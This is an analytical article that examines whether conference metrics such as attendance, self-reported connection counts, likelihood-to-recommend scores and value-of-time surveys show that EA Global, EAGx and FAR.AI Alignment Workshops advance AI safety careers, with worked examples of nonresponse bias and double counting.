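# Connection counts and attendee surveys as evidence that conferences advance AI safety careers

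## The conferences and what their organizers measure

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People who want a career in it often go to conferences early on. They spend a weekend in one-to-one conversations with researchers, employers and funders, hoping to find advice, a collaborator or a job lead. Organizers would like to know how often that happens, but careers take years to develop, so they mostly publish what they can count sooner: how many people came, how many new contacts each attendee reports, how readily attendees would recommend the event to a friend, and what it cost. It is unclear how closely those figures reflect career progress.

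The largest of these events grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or working lives, and then do it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit, runs the movement's main conference series, EA Global. According to staff recollections in CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), there had been 24 conferences since 2015. People entering AI safety use EA Global, but it also covers several other causes, including animal welfare.

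### The events

*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026), a review of CEA's own programmes, reports that CEA's three EA Global conferences in 2025 drew 2,943 different people, up from 2,294 the year before. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), by Robert Harling, who leads the programme, gives 1,596 attendees for the London event that June, the largest EA Global so far. CEA selects attendees by application and aims the series at people who are already starting to take substantial steps, such as changing careers. For 2026, it scheduled conferences in San Francisco in February, London in May and a city on the US East Coast in October or November, according to IvanB's call for applications.

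A second series, EAGx, consists of regional conferences for newcomers, run by local teams with CEA's money and support. Li and colleagues count ten of them in 2025, with 3,238 attendees in total. They report 20 percent growth over 2024, but the two attendance figures they give work out to 13 percent. One of the biggest, in Amsterdam in December 2025, drew 517 people, according to *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* by its team lead, James Herbert. Attendees at EA Global pay part of the cost and CEA covers the rest, about $850 per person in London.

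Apart from these two series, there are smaller events devoted specifically to AI safety. Some are retreats of several days where a group sketches out projects, and others are summer schools or one-day meetings. The listing *Effective altruism events* includes the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague and a Foresight Institute workshop in Berlin on secure and sovereign AI. The site AI Safety Tracker lists the Technical AI Safety Conference, a free one-day event in Oxford in May 2026 that welcomed people with no research experience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the company Noeon Research organized it.

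FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the Alignment Workshops, the best-known series for established researchers. They last one or two days, and FAR.AI often holds them alongside a big machine-learning conference so that researchers already in town can attend. The first, in San Francisco in February 2023, had 80 attendees, according to FAR.AI's *Past Events*. The next three drew 149, 129 and 160 people, according to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* and *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 150 researchers in April 2025, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 300 that December. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, called San Diego FAR.AI's largest workshop yet. The next two were smaller. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 people in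 March 2026, and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports nearly 200 that July.

Philanthropists pay much of the cost of these conferences. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building* (2025) records a two-year, $6.65 million grant for FAR.AI's events and field-building, made in April 2025 on the recommendation of the funder Open Philanthropy. The grant also covers staff and outreach, so dividing it by the number of people at the workshops would not give a cost per attendee. FAR.AI's announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, among several backers of the organization as a whole. FAR.AI planned to use the money to run three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two.

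### Why people looking for AI safety work attend

Attendees can watch many of the talks later on YouTube, but the conversations are harder to get elsewhere. In *10 Years of EA Global*, Charlotte Darnell, who has hosted the first-timers' workshop at EA Global, describes how some attendees spend their days in back-to-back meetings, looking for jobs, collaborators or comments on a project, while others sit in the talks and many do some of both. Employers come for these conversations too, and Harling recalls spending the 2023 London conference partly in talks with people he might hire. Frances Lorenz, now on the events team, says that at her first EA Global, in London in 2021, the head of another organization contacted her to offer advice because he had seen that she was trying to build up an AI safety community.

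*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) gives a newcomer's view of the Alignment Workshops. Its author had moved from physics and industry machine learning into a research fellowship in Cambridge. FAR.AI asked applicants to its London workshop what they hoped to do there and whom they wanted to meet, and an app listed all attendees and let them book meetings with each other. The author had three or four booked meetings a day and many unplanned ones, and asked one person after another the same technical question. People in two separate meetings recommended talking to the same third researcher, who had worked on the problem for longer and went through the project as a reviewer would. Over coffee, another researcher shared a paper in progress and suggested getting in touch after the fellowship about a possible collaboration.

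The author acknowledges that the account is only one person's. It is still useful because it shows in detail what organizers hope happens several thousand times, and where the record usually ends. By the end of the conference, no one could have reported more than a "possible collaboration".

### From attendance to a hire

Organizers rely on a chain of events that they rarely spell out in full. An attendee meets people at the conference, and some of those meetings lead to a connection, which in CEA's surveys means a person the attendee now feels comfortable asking for a favour. Some connections lead to a job application or a joint project, and some of those lead to a hire or published work. People drop out at every step, so a large number of connections could lead to many hires and publications or almost none.

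Organizers learn about the links in this chain at different times. The end-of-event survey reaches attendees at or just after the close of the conference, when they know whom they met but little else. A follow-up survey some months later can ask about applications, projects and jobs. All but two of the figures that CEA and the EAGx teams publish measure some part of this chain, and the other two measure things outside it.

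| Published figure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | People who came | 2,943 at EA Global in 2025 (Li and colleagues) |
| Meetings | Conversations held | Probably over 10,000 at London 2025 (Harling) |
| Connection count | New contacts, as attendees report them | 10 per attendee in Amsterdam (Herbert) |
| Follow-up story | An application, project or hire, for those who tell of one | A volunteer whom CEA later recruited (*10 Years of EA Global*) |
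| Job record | People in relevant jobs, whatever led them there | About 2,700 in 2025 (Li and colleagues) |
| Likelihood to recommend (LTR) | Attendees' opinion of the event, from 0 to 10 | 9.07 at London 2025 (Harling) |
| Cost per attendee | The price of getting one person to the event | About $850 net at London 2025 (Harling) |

Likelihood to recommend (LTR) and cost don't measure progress from attendance to a career outcome. An attendee can love a conference that changes nothing in their career, and a conference with a low cost per attendee can have a high cost per hire. The connection count probably appeals to organizers because it is closer to a career outcome than attendance is, and they can have it within days. EAGx teams set targets for it. Herbert's team aimed for ten new connections per attendee and got ten, and *EAGxAustralasia 2025 retrospective* gives fostering connections between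 attendees as an example of its team's broad goals.

For its job record, CEA uses public LinkedIn data to look up people who took part in its programmes in the previous three calendar years, and counts those who held what it classes as a high-impact job in the current year. The programmes include online courses and local groups as well as conferences. Li and colleagues state explicitly that the measure does not attribute the jobs to CEA. It shows that someone took part and has a relevant job, but not whether or how taking part led to the job.

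The volunteer in the table is Angelina Li, who later became the lead author of the same review. At EA Global in Boston in 2017, Amy Labenz, who ran CEA's events, noted down that Li had done well as a volunteer. Five years later, Labenz wrote to ask whether Li would consider a job on the team. Li believes none of this would have happened if she had not volunteered. A follow-up survey sent a few months after the conference would have missed this outcome, and Li might not have listed Labenz as a connection at the conference itself. Surveys must miss some real effects of conferences in this way, though how many is unknown.

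### Four ideas needed to read the figures

The *response rate* is the share of attendees who answer a survey. Harling's LTR score for London is based on answers from 523 of the 1,596 attendees, a response rate of about 33 percent, so it describes only that third of attendees.

*Nonresponse bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people attend a retreat, and the 30 who fill in the form report ten new connections each. An organizer who assumes that everyone did as well will report 1,000 connections. If the other 70 made only four each, the true figure is 580. The error can also run the other way, since the attendees who had the most meetings may not have had time to fill in the form. A low response rate leaves more room for error, though it doesn't prove that a figure is wrong.

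A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the person had not attended or the event had not taken place. The newcomer in London met a researcher who gave expert comments on the project. Two people had independently thought of that researcher, so a supervisor on the fellowship might well have done so too, and an email might have connected them a few weeks later. In that case, the workshop saved a few weeks and led to a better conversation. If nobody else would have made the link, the workshop deserves full credit for the connection, but the connection count is the same in both cases.

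Researchers cannot observe what would have happened to attendees had they stayed home, so they look for a *comparison group* of similar people who did not attend. Suppose 20 fellows go to a workshop and 10 of them find AI safety jobs within a year, as do 6 of 20 similar fellows who stayed home. A first estimate of the workshop's effect is then four jobs, not ten. But similar fellows are hard to find. By the newcomer's estimate, FAR.AI invited roughly 15 percent of the fellows who applied for London. If it picked the most promising, they would have found jobs more often than the rest even if the workshop had been cancelled.

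### Totals that pool every cause

CEA reports over 18,000 attendees and over 155,000 connections at EA Global since 2018, or between eight and nine connections per attendee. These totals cover every cause that the conferences serve, so a connection between two animal-welfare campaigners counts the same as one between an alignment researcher and a hiring manager. Neither *10 Years of EA Global* nor the growth review by Li and colleagues breaks down attendance, connections or jobs by cause, and a "high-impact job" in the job record can also be in any of these causes.

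The conferences also cover causes other than AI safety. The 2025 London conference had a panel on insect farming as well as a closing session on effective altruism and AI safety. The most detailed success story in CEA's anniversary post is about the welfare of farmed shrimp, whose advocates gained attention after a panel at EA Global in 2022. Herbert's headline results for Amsterdam include 57 pledges to give money to charity, which have no particular bearing on AI safety careers.

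An average of eight or nine connections per attendee is weak evidence of how many AI safety attendees in particular make. They might make more if many other attendees work in their field, or fewer if many newcomers compete for the time of the few who are hiring. CEA's events team now has a lead for AI events, and figures from such events would avoid this problem.

### What FAR.AI publishes

Everyone at FAR.AI's workshops is there for AI safety. The write-ups of the San Diego, London and Seoul workshops give the number of participants and describe the programme talk by talk, often very well. None of the three reports a survey score, a count of connections or a tally of later jobs and papers. FAR.AI's *Events* page adds testimonials, including one from Brad Knox of the University of Texas, who rates the workshop the most productive academic event he has attended for the time it took. The January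 2026 funding announcement sums up the events' record as having convened "thousands of AI researchers and policymakers". FAR.AI may well survey its attendees and share the answers only with its funders. From the published accounts, an outsider can check attendance but hardly anything that came of it.

Two of FAR.AI's smaller meetings are exceptions. *What's New at FAR.AI* describes an international dialogue of senior scientists that ended in a joint statement with policy recommendations. *Past Events* credits an April 2024 workshop in Berkeley with a position paper on "Guaranteed Safe AI", a family of approaches that seek quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. The paper is a final result that anyone can look up. But FAR.AI notes that the scientists it invited had already converged on these ideas independently, so they might have written something together anyway, perhaps later. Both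 meetings also brought together people who were already leading scientists, so the results are little evidence about whether a newcomer gets a job.

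## How a connection count is produced and where it can err

At the end of each EA Global, CEA asks attendees how many new connections they made there, meaning people they now feel comfortable asking for a favour. CEA's *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024) gives the examples of asking someone to read a draft blog post and approaching someone as a possible collaborator on a project. New connections can include people the attendee had known for a while but did not feel able to approach until after the event. CEA also asks how many of these connections might be "impactful", meaning that they might speed up the attendee's path to impact, for example by leading to a job.

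CEA turns the answers into a total with one multiplication:

total connections = N × m

A connection count is the number of attendees multiplied by the average number of new connections reported by those who answered the survey. *The best EA Global yet?* (2022), CEA's report on its October 2021 London conference, calls this count the events team's core metric. About 900 people attended in person, and the survey respondents among them reported an average of 10.24 new connections. Another 630 attended online, and the respondents among them reported an average of 2.41. This gives 900 × 10.24, or about 9,200 connections, in person and 630 × 2.41, or about 1,500, online. CEA published the total as approximately 10,700.

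In the same report, CEA describes the favour test as "a relatively high bar". *Supporting online connections*, which describes an attempt to match EA Global's connection count through the movement's online forum, suggests that people usually pass the test after a half-hour conversation. Both descriptions can be true because most pairs of attendees at a large conference never talk for half an hour.

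### People who do not answer

The multiplication assumes that people who did not answer the survey made as many connections as people who did. In London in 2021, 666 of the roughly 900 in-person attendees (74 percent) answered, and they reported about 6,800 connections. The remaining 2,400 in the in-person total are CEA's extrapolation to the roughly 234 people who did not answer. At the Bay Area conference in February 2024, only 184 of 820 attendees answered, which CEA acknowledged was below its usual rate. They reported an average of 9.05 connections each, or about 1,700 in total. CEA's method would estimate a total of about 7,400 for all attendees, more than three quarters of which would be attributed to people who did not answer.

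A small change to the formula shows how much this matters:

total connections = N × m × [r + (1 − r)k]

Here r is the response rate, and k is the average number of connections among non-respondents divided by the average among respondents. If k is 1, the formula reduces to CEA's. If k is 0.5, non-respondents made half as many connections on average, and the in-person total for London in 2021 falls by 13 percent, from 9,200 to 9,200 × (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.5), or about 8,000. At the 33 percent response rate of the 2025 London conference, the same assumption would reduce a total by about 34 percent. The table gives the reduction for several response rates and values of k.

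| Response rate | k = 0.75 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% (London 2021, in person) | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| 39% (online attendees, 2021) | 15% | 31% | 46% |
| 33% (London 2025) | 17% | 34% | 50% |
| 22% (Bay Area 2024) | 19% | 39% | 58% |

Nobody has measured k. CEA expects it to be below 1, because people who engage more with a conference are more likely both to make connections and to fill in the survey. It expects a larger error for online events, where fewer people respond and engagement varies more between attendees. k could also be above 1, which would make the published totals too low.

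CEA ran one check on the 2021 data. Partway through the survey, it began offering free books to people who completed it. If reluctant respondents had made fewer connections, the average should have been lower among people who answered late or only after the offer. CEA found no such pattern and concluded that it was probably not overestimating the total by much.

This is a reasonable test, and it makes a very low k less likely for the in-person side of that conference, but it can't rule it out. People who answer a survey to get a free book still differ from people who won't answer even then, and the least engaged attendees may have gone home before the conference ended. One attendee joked in the comments that the organizers had held the last night's vegan dinner "for ransom" until everyone filled in the form, but that kind of pressure wouldn't reach anyone who had already left. The check also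 comes from an event where three quarters of in-person attendees answered, so it gives little reassurance about one where fewer than a quarter did.

CEA could probably estimate non-respondents' connections better with data it already has. Attendees book one-to-one meetings through an app called Swapcard, which also records the meetings of people who don't answer the survey. The events team found in 2021 that attendees with more meetings also reported more connections. If non-respondents had half as many booked meetings as respondents, a sensible guess for k, the ratio of non-respondents' average connections to respondents', would be around 0.5.

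The app would still miss unplanned conversations, and booked meetings and reported connections don't always move together from year to year. Between the Bay Area conferences of 2023 and 2024, booked meetings per person rose from 5.26 to 6.73, while reported connections fell from 11.5 to 9.05. Attendees may have met more people by chance in 2023, or a different sort of person may have answered the survey in 2024, but the published averages aren't enough to tell which.

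### What one reported connection stands for

Even if every attendee answered the survey, the total would not be a count of relationships, because two people who meet and like each other can each report the other. CEA's method then records two connections for one pair. If every connection in the London 2021 total were mutual, the 10,700 connections would amount to about 5,350 pairs. Counting each side makes sense as a measure of what attendees gained, since both people may benefit from knowing each other, but it is misleading if a reader takes 10,700 to be the number of new relationships.

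Many connections are probably not mutual. Attendees report only whether they would feel comfortable asking someone for help, and nobody checks whether that person would agree or even remember the conversation. A student trying to enter AI safety may count a senior researcher as a connection after a friendly half hour, but the researcher, after a dozen similar conversations, may not count the student. The survey doesn't measure the researcher's willingness to help, which is what matters for the student's career.

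People also differ in what they would call a favour and in how shy they are about asking for one. After the same conversations, a confident attendee could report 20 connections and a more hesitant one five. These differences may roughly cancel out in the average for a large event, as long as the mix of people stays the same, but they are more of a problem when comparing events that attract different people. *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, an analysis by the head of CEA's Community Events Programme, says that some respondents probably don't read the survey questions as CEA intended, and that attendees are likely to have different standards for an "impactful" connection. It still treats the plain count as more reliable than the impactful one, because attendees gave about the same number when asked again months later. This consistency makes careless answering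 less likely, but someone can be consistently wrong about whether a stranger would help them.

A few extreme answers can also distort the average. With 184 responses, one person who writes 100 when the accurate answer is 10 raises the average by about 0.5. When the average is multiplied by 820 attendees, that error adds about 400 connections to the total. Publishing the median next to the average would show whether this had happened.

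### Totals across years

CEA's yearly totals suggest rapid growth, but they don't all cover the same kinds of event.

| Year | Connections | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8,938 | In-person events, without EAGx |
| 2020 | 15,521 | Online events, with EAGx |
| 2021 | 17,108 | Online and in-person events, without EAGx |
| 2024 | About 27,000 | Three EA Global conferences |

CEA warns that the 2020 figure is probably too high relative to 2019, because all the 2020 events were online. It still considers the method good enough for "some comparison between events and years". That seems right when the format and response rate stay about the same, but it is harder to defend when they change. CEA judged the 2021 London conference probably more valuable than all its 2019 events combined, and the connection totals, 10,700 for London and 8,938 for 2019, are consistent with that. If non-respondents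 in London made half as many connections as respondents, both in person and online, the London total falls to about 9,100. The 2019 total would also need a correction, and its size depends on how many people answered the surveys that year.

For 2024, CEA's events team reported over 27,000 connections from 2,870 attendees, or about 9.4 each. It classed about 11,500 of them as impactful, or four each. If a third of attendees answered the survey and the others made half as many connections, the total would be about 18,000, or 9,000 pairs if all of those connections were mutual. These assumptions are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that the published figure is compatible with anywhere from about 9,000 to 27,000 new relationships, and possibly with numbers outside that range.

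In their growth review, Li and colleagues count 2,294 different people at EA Global in 2024, while the events team reports 2,870 attendees. If both figures cover the same three conferences, about a fifth of the places went to people who had already attended another one that year. Any new connections these people made belong in the total. But they may also report someone they counted at an earlier conference, especially if they have talked to that person only once and still feel unsure about asking for a favour. CEA's definition excludes such repeats, but attendees have to remember whom they counted before.

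The largest published total is the 155,000 connections since 2018 that *10 Years of EA Global* describes as "meaningful connections reported by attendees". "Reported" is misleading, because here too CEA almost certainly multiplied the survey average by the number of attendees, which would attribute a large share of the 155,000 to people who never answered. The total averages about 8.6 connections per attendee, close to what respondents give in individual surveys. If CEA had added up only the connections people wrote down, the average would probably be much lower. For example, if half of attendees answered and gave an average of nine, the sum would come to 4.5 per attendee.

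The word "meaningful" doesn't seem to indicate a stricter test either. An average of 8.6 matches the ordinary connection count, whereas respondents in 2023 and 2024 rated only about four of their connections as impactful. Applying the 2024 proportion to the whole period would give about 66,000 impactful connections, but that would be a guess because CEA only began asking about impactful connections in early 2023.

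A cumulative total also never goes down. A connection made in 2018 still counts even if the two people have not spoken since or one of them left the field in 2020. The 155,000 is therefore a rough tally of how often attendees came away feeling that they could ask someone for help, not an estimate of how many working relationships exist today.

### Other events ask other questions

At least three smaller AI safety events have published an average number of connections per person, but their organizers did not all ask about the same thing. The Virtual AI Safety Unconference was an online event in May 2024 where participants proposed and ran the sessions. Zurich AI Safety Day was a one-day conference in September 2025 for more than 200 people, and the AI Safety Europe Retreat was a smaller gathering for people working in the field.

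| Event | What counts as a connection | Average |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global Bay Area 2024 | Someone the attendee feels comfortable asking for a favour | 9.05 |
| AI Safety Europe Retreat | An additional person in AI safety whom the participant would ask for a professional favour of about 30 minutes | 6.7 |
| Zurich AI Safety Day | A new "meaningful" connection | About 5 |
| Virtual AI Safety Unconference | A new "we'll-stay-in-touch" connection | 1.8 |

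The retreat's question is the most precise of the four because it gives examples of the favour, such as a call about research ideas or comments on a draft, and counts only people who work on AI safety. For someone who wants an AI safety career, the retreat's 6.7 connections might therefore be worth more than the Bay Area's 9.05. The public summary of Zurich AI Safety Day doesn't define "meaningful". The unconference's test, staying in touch, could be stricter than CEA's because it suggests a continuing relationship, or looser because people often promise to stay in touch and then don't.

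The averages would not be comparable even if the questions were identical, because the events differ in length, size and format. The Zurich event lasted ten hours, while EA Global takes a weekend. Holding an event online also lowers the count. In CEA's analysis of its late 2022 events, attendees made an average of 7.8 connections at in-person EAGx conferences and 3.7 at the virtual one. The unconference was also online, so its average of 1.8 may reflect the format more than how well the organizers ran it.

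The size of an event can also limit its connection count. Seven retreats that CEA funded in late 2022 had 129 participants in total, or about 18 each. Participants made 6.8 connections on average, or about four in ten of the other people at their retreat. The Bay Area average of 9.05 came from a conference with 820 attendees, so it represents about one in 90 of the people there. Attendees at a large conference seem to run out of time well before they run out of people to meet, while those at a retreat can run out of either. A retreat's lower average is therefore weak evidence that it is a worse place to meet someone useful.

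CEA devoted the Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, a group of causes that includes AI and engineered pandemics, and some attendees complained that it focused too much on AI. This makes it closer to an AI safety conference than an ordinary EA Global is. Its attendees reported slightly fewer connections than the 2023 average of 9.72, and a slightly higher number of impactful ones (4.15 against 4.09). These figures give no sign that people at an AI-heavy event make far more or far fewer connections than other attendees, although differences this small mean little with a response rate of 22 percent.

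The count also depends on how organizers extrapolate from the survey, and for an online event, the choice of who counts as an attendee can matter more than anything in the survey. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* reports that 400 people registered, 140 to 150 joined the event's chat server and about 60 to 100 took part in sessions. Only 19 answered the survey, reporting an average of 1.8 connections each. That average gives about 34 connections for the respondents alone, 108 to 180 for everyone active in sessions, and 720 for everyone who registered. Horizon Omega estimated 30 to 100, which is more cautious than CEA's method would have been.

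### Quantity and quality

In February 2022, Nuño Sempere commented on CEA's report about London from an account he had created for "perhaps-flawed frank criticism". His main objection was that the metric counts connections without measuring their quality. He thought CEA should want useful connections, and doubted that doubling the number of junior participants would produce many more of them.

Sempere's model divides attendees into juniors, who are looking for opportunities, and seniors, who have opportunities to give. If CEA doubles the number of juniors, connections between juniors go up, but connections between seniors may go down because juniors take up more of their time. The effect on connections between juniors and seniors is unclear, because seniors might find better matches in a larger crowd or might have to talk to many more people before finding a match. Separate events for seniors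 would help them meet each other but would take them away from the juniors.

Suppose a conference has 100 seniors and 400 juniors, and everyone makes ten connections with people chosen at random. CEA then admits another 400 juniors.

| Reported connections | 500 attendees | 900 attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Between two juniors | 3,200 | 7,110 |
| Between a junior and a senior | 1,600 | 1,780 |
| Between two seniors | 200 | 110 |
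| Total | 5,000 | 9,000 |

The total rises by 80 percent, and almost all of the increase comes from juniors meeting other juniors. Each junior meets 1.1 seniors on average, down from two. Connections between juniors can be valuable too, since newcomers do start projects together, but neither person is likely to have a job to offer. Each of the 4,000 additional connections still counts the same as each of the first 5,000.

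CEA had made much the same assumption in its report. It estimated that by roughly doubling the in-person side of the London conference at short notice, it had added about 3,900 connections. This assumed that each person would have made the same number of connections with 500 people in the building as with 900. (Its rounded figures imply 4,100.) The estimate may be about right as a number of connections, but it leaves out any change in who met whom.

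Sempere thought his model was close to what was happening. In London, he found the average participant less promising than in earlier years. He had a harder time finding people he benefited from talking to, but an easier time finding people he could help. He recognized that this could be partly because he had become more senior. His argument is stronger evidence than this anecdote, which is only one person's impression of a conference with 900 people.

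Another commenter objected that if the additional juniors are as promising as the earlier ones, seniors should be able to find equally good matches among them, and the event as a whole should not lose value. The commenter suspected that Sempere's real concern was a lower bar for admission. Even then, the commenter wrote, the benefit to several hundred new attendees might outweigh the loss to those who would have come anyway. Sempere called these good comments and said that a fall in average quality was the explanation that stood out most to him. The loss also depends a lot on how well people can choose whom they meet. In the invented example, seniors lose contact with each other even if every junior is excellent, because meetings are random. With a good app and a searchable list of attendees, they could avoid much of that loss.

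Ollie, replying for CEA's events team, wrote that they "basically agree". He described the connection count as one of the team's decent, measurable proxies for good outcomes and said the team was working on something better. One idea was to count "critical connections", meaning those that cause something good to happen. He added that the post was an interim update on the event, not CEA's whole evaluation.

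He offered one piece of evidence on quality, from data he called "pretty scrappy". About 80 percent of attendees in 2021 ticked a box for having made an important professional connection, such as a possible employer, funder or collaborator, which was about the same share as at earlier conferences. Severe dilution would probably have lowered the share, so this counts somewhat against Sempere. But an attendee who met one useful person and an attendee who met five would both tick the box, so the average number of useful contacts could have dropped a long way without changing the 80 percent.

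Sempere had also suggested ways to test whether connections are real, since he suspected that many are "a bit fake". CEA could ask a random sample of attendees to contact the people they had counted and see who replied, or ask a few months later whether anyone had followed up. Ollie replied that the team shared this scepticism and already had plans to check. Another commenter proposed asking attendees to name their connections, then showing them the list a year later and asking how many had proved valuable.

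The list of names would address several of the problems above. CEA could see when two people had named each other, which would deal with double counting and show how many connections are one-sided. It could also spot people whom an attendee had already named at an earlier event. But a form that asks for ten names takes longer to fill in than one that asks for a number, and some attendees would not want to tell CEA whom they had met. Fewer people might answer, which would make the nonresponse problem worse. CEA would probably learn more by trying the form on a random sample of attendees, and following up with those who don't reply, than by asking everyone.

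A year after this exchange, CEA added a question about impactful connections, which partly meets the objection because attendees have to separate contacts who might affect their careers from the rest. But they still make that judgement on their own, and in the end-of-event survey they make it before the meeting has led to anything.

The plain count still influenced decisions. In the comments on *How much do EAGs cost and why*, the EA Global team said that in theory it should aim for changes in people's career plans, weighted by impact, per dollar spent. In practice it mostly tracked connections, attendance, how valuable people found the event and other things that are easy to measure. The team thought it would be a mistake to go by connections per dollar alone, since that might mean running only virtual conferences. *Supporting online connections* initially judged ideas for the forum by whether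 they could produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted connections a year, roughly the output of one EA Global, and none looked likely to. It now favors aiming directly for jobs and collaborations, even if that produces fewer connections in total.

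## Satisfaction scores and how attendees value their time

In CEA's end-of-event survey, attendees also rate how likely they would be to recommend the conference to a friend or colleague with similar interests, from 0 ("not at all likely") to 10 ("extremely likely"). The average is the likelihood-to-recommend (LTR) score, which CEA has used to argue that its spending cuts did not make the conferences worse. In a newer question, attendees judge how good a use of time the conference was compared with what they would otherwise have done. Neither question is about jobs or projects, so how useful the answers are as evidence about careers depends on whether people who liked a conference go on to do more afterwards.

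### Two summaries of the same answers

Some organizers turn the answers to the recommendation question into a net promoter score, a measure that companies use to track how customers feel about them:

net promoter score = % answering 9 or 10 − % answering 0 to 6

The result can be anywhere from −100 to 100. People who answer 7 or 8 count as respondents but don't raise or lower the score directly. Two events with the same average can therefore get very different net promoter scores, as in this invented example with ten respondents at each workshop:

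| Workshop | Answers | Average | Net promoter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight 9s and two 4s | 8 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| B | Ten 8s | 8 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Workshop A has a much higher net promoter score, although two of its attendees were unhappy and nobody at workshop B was. If those two had answered 0 instead of 4, workshop A's average would drop to 7.2, but its net promoter score would still be 60. The formula treats an answer of 9 as different in kind from an 8, and there is little public evidence for these cut-offs. A chart of how many people gave each answer would be more informative than either summary.

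Herbert, whose team published both figures for Amsterdam, suspects that the net promoter score doesn't measure quite what it is supposed to. He still thinks it is a reasonable measure of overall quality, and that it makes comparison with events outside effective altruism easier because many other organizations use it.

### The scores since 2018

The averages up to 2020 in the table below come from SEADS, a Swiss data science group that analysed old conference surveys at CEA's request. The later ones come from CEA and the EAGx teams, some of them in CEA's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*.

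| Event | Average LTR | Net promoter score |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global London 2018 | 8.44 | |
| EA Global London 2019 | 8.51 | |
| EA Global, online, March 2020 | 7.82 | |
| EA Global London 2021, in person | 9.1 | 73 |
| EA Global London 2021, online | 8.1 | 29 |
| EA Global 2023, three events | 8.70 | |
| EA Global 2024, three events | About 8.8 | |
| EAGx Mexico City, March 2025 | 8.97 | |
| EA Global London 2025 | 9.07 | |
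| EAGx Amsterdam, December 2025 | 8.86 | 63 |

In August 2025, *A reflection on EA Global London* described that year's 9.07 as the "highest-ever recorded LTR" for an EA Global. But CEA had already reported 9.1 for in-person attendees at London 2021 and called that a record too. Rounding could explain this only if the 2021 score was between 9.05 and 9.07. A likelier explanation is that the 2025 comparison used a single 2021 score that combined in-person and online attendees. Averaging the two groups' scores, weighted by the approximate number of respondents in each, gives about 8.8. CEA has not said which comparison it made.

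In February 2026, Li and colleagues made a narrower claim, that London 2025 had the highest satisfaction score "in the last 4 years", a period that leaves out October 2021. That claim is consistent with all the published figures, so it is the better version to quote. They also reported that all three EA Global conferences in 2025 had higher average satisfaction than in 2024.

The difference between 9.07 and 9.1 is too small to matter. At the in-person EA Globals that SEADS analysed, individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If answers in London in 2025 were similarly spread out, chance could move the average of the 523 responses by about 0.1 in either direction. For the 184 responses from the Bay Area in 2024, the margin is about 0.2, nearly as large as the rise from 8.54 at the previous year's Bay Area event. Neither margin accounts for nonresponse bias.

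Larger changes are more informative. The lowest EA Global score in the table is from March 2020, when CEA organized its first virtual conference at very short notice. The Meta Coordination Forum, a small CEA meeting for leaders of community-building organizations, scored 7.70 in 2023 and 8.94 in 2024. The Summit on Existential Security, a CEA event for people working to reduce existential risk, rose from 8.37 to 8.97 over the same period while growing from 168 to 213 attendees. If an event's score falls by a whole point, there is probably a problem with the event, though the organizers may just have invited a different group of people.

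A high average can also hide who benefits. London 2021 scored 9.1 even though Sempere had trouble finding useful conversations there. The average can still go up if newcomers are delighted while a smaller number of senior researchers get less out of the event.

### What the recommendation question picks up

CEA had asked SEADS which parts of a conference were associated with high LTR scores. SEADS grouped the other survey questions into community (such as feeling welcome or meeting new people), content (such as the quality of talks) and logistics (such as food), then built statistical models to see how well the answers predicted LTR. The community questions predicted it best for the London conferences of 2018 and 2019 and the three EAGx conferences of 2019. This weakly supports using LTR as a sign that attendees are meeting each other.

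However, the models explained only 13 to 21 percent of the variation in LTR between respondents. SEADS also warns that the links it found are correlations. A sociable person might make more contacts and also give higher scores, without the contacts having caused the higher scores.

The 2018 and 2019 surveys also had a question about overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5. CEA expected satisfaction and LTR to move together, but SEADS found that they were not well correlated. In 2018, the San Francisco conference had higher satisfaction than London (3.98 against 3.51) but a lower LTR (8.21 against 8.44). Content and logistics mattered more for satisfaction than for LTR, and at the 2019 EAGx conferences the community questions mattered much less for satisfaction than content or logistics. Because the two measures can rank events in opposite orders, it's risky to treat either as a measure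 of how good an event was, let alone of its effect on anyone's career.

LTR may partly measure how people feel about effective altruism itself. In San Francisco in 2019, CEA asked attendees how strongly they would recommend effective altruism in general, and their answers correlated well with LTR. Committed members of the movement may give its conferences high scores whether or not they met anyone useful. This would be a particular problem when comparing EA Global with AI safety events that draw more people from outside the movement.

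### How many times more valuable

CEA first asked attendees to compare the value of the conference with what they would otherwise have done at EA Global Boston in 2023. According to *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)*, respondents choose from bands ranging from a waste of time, worth less than 10 percent of the alternative, to more than ten times as valuable as the alternative. For 2024, CEA reported that attendees found EA Global about 6 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and EAGx conferences about 5 to 6 times as valuable.

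An average of this kind is very sensitive to a few enthusiastic people. Suppose ten attendees give the following answers:

| Value compared with the alternative | Attendees |
|---|---|
| Half as valuable | 2 |
| The same | 3 |
| Twice as valuable | 2 |
| Five times as valuable | 2 |
| More than ten times as valuable | 1 |

The average is 2 without the person in the top band. It rises to 2.8 if the organizer counts that person's answer as 10, and to 4.8 if the organizer counts it as 30. The median is 1.5 in both cases, and half of the attendees got no more out of the event than they would have from staying home.

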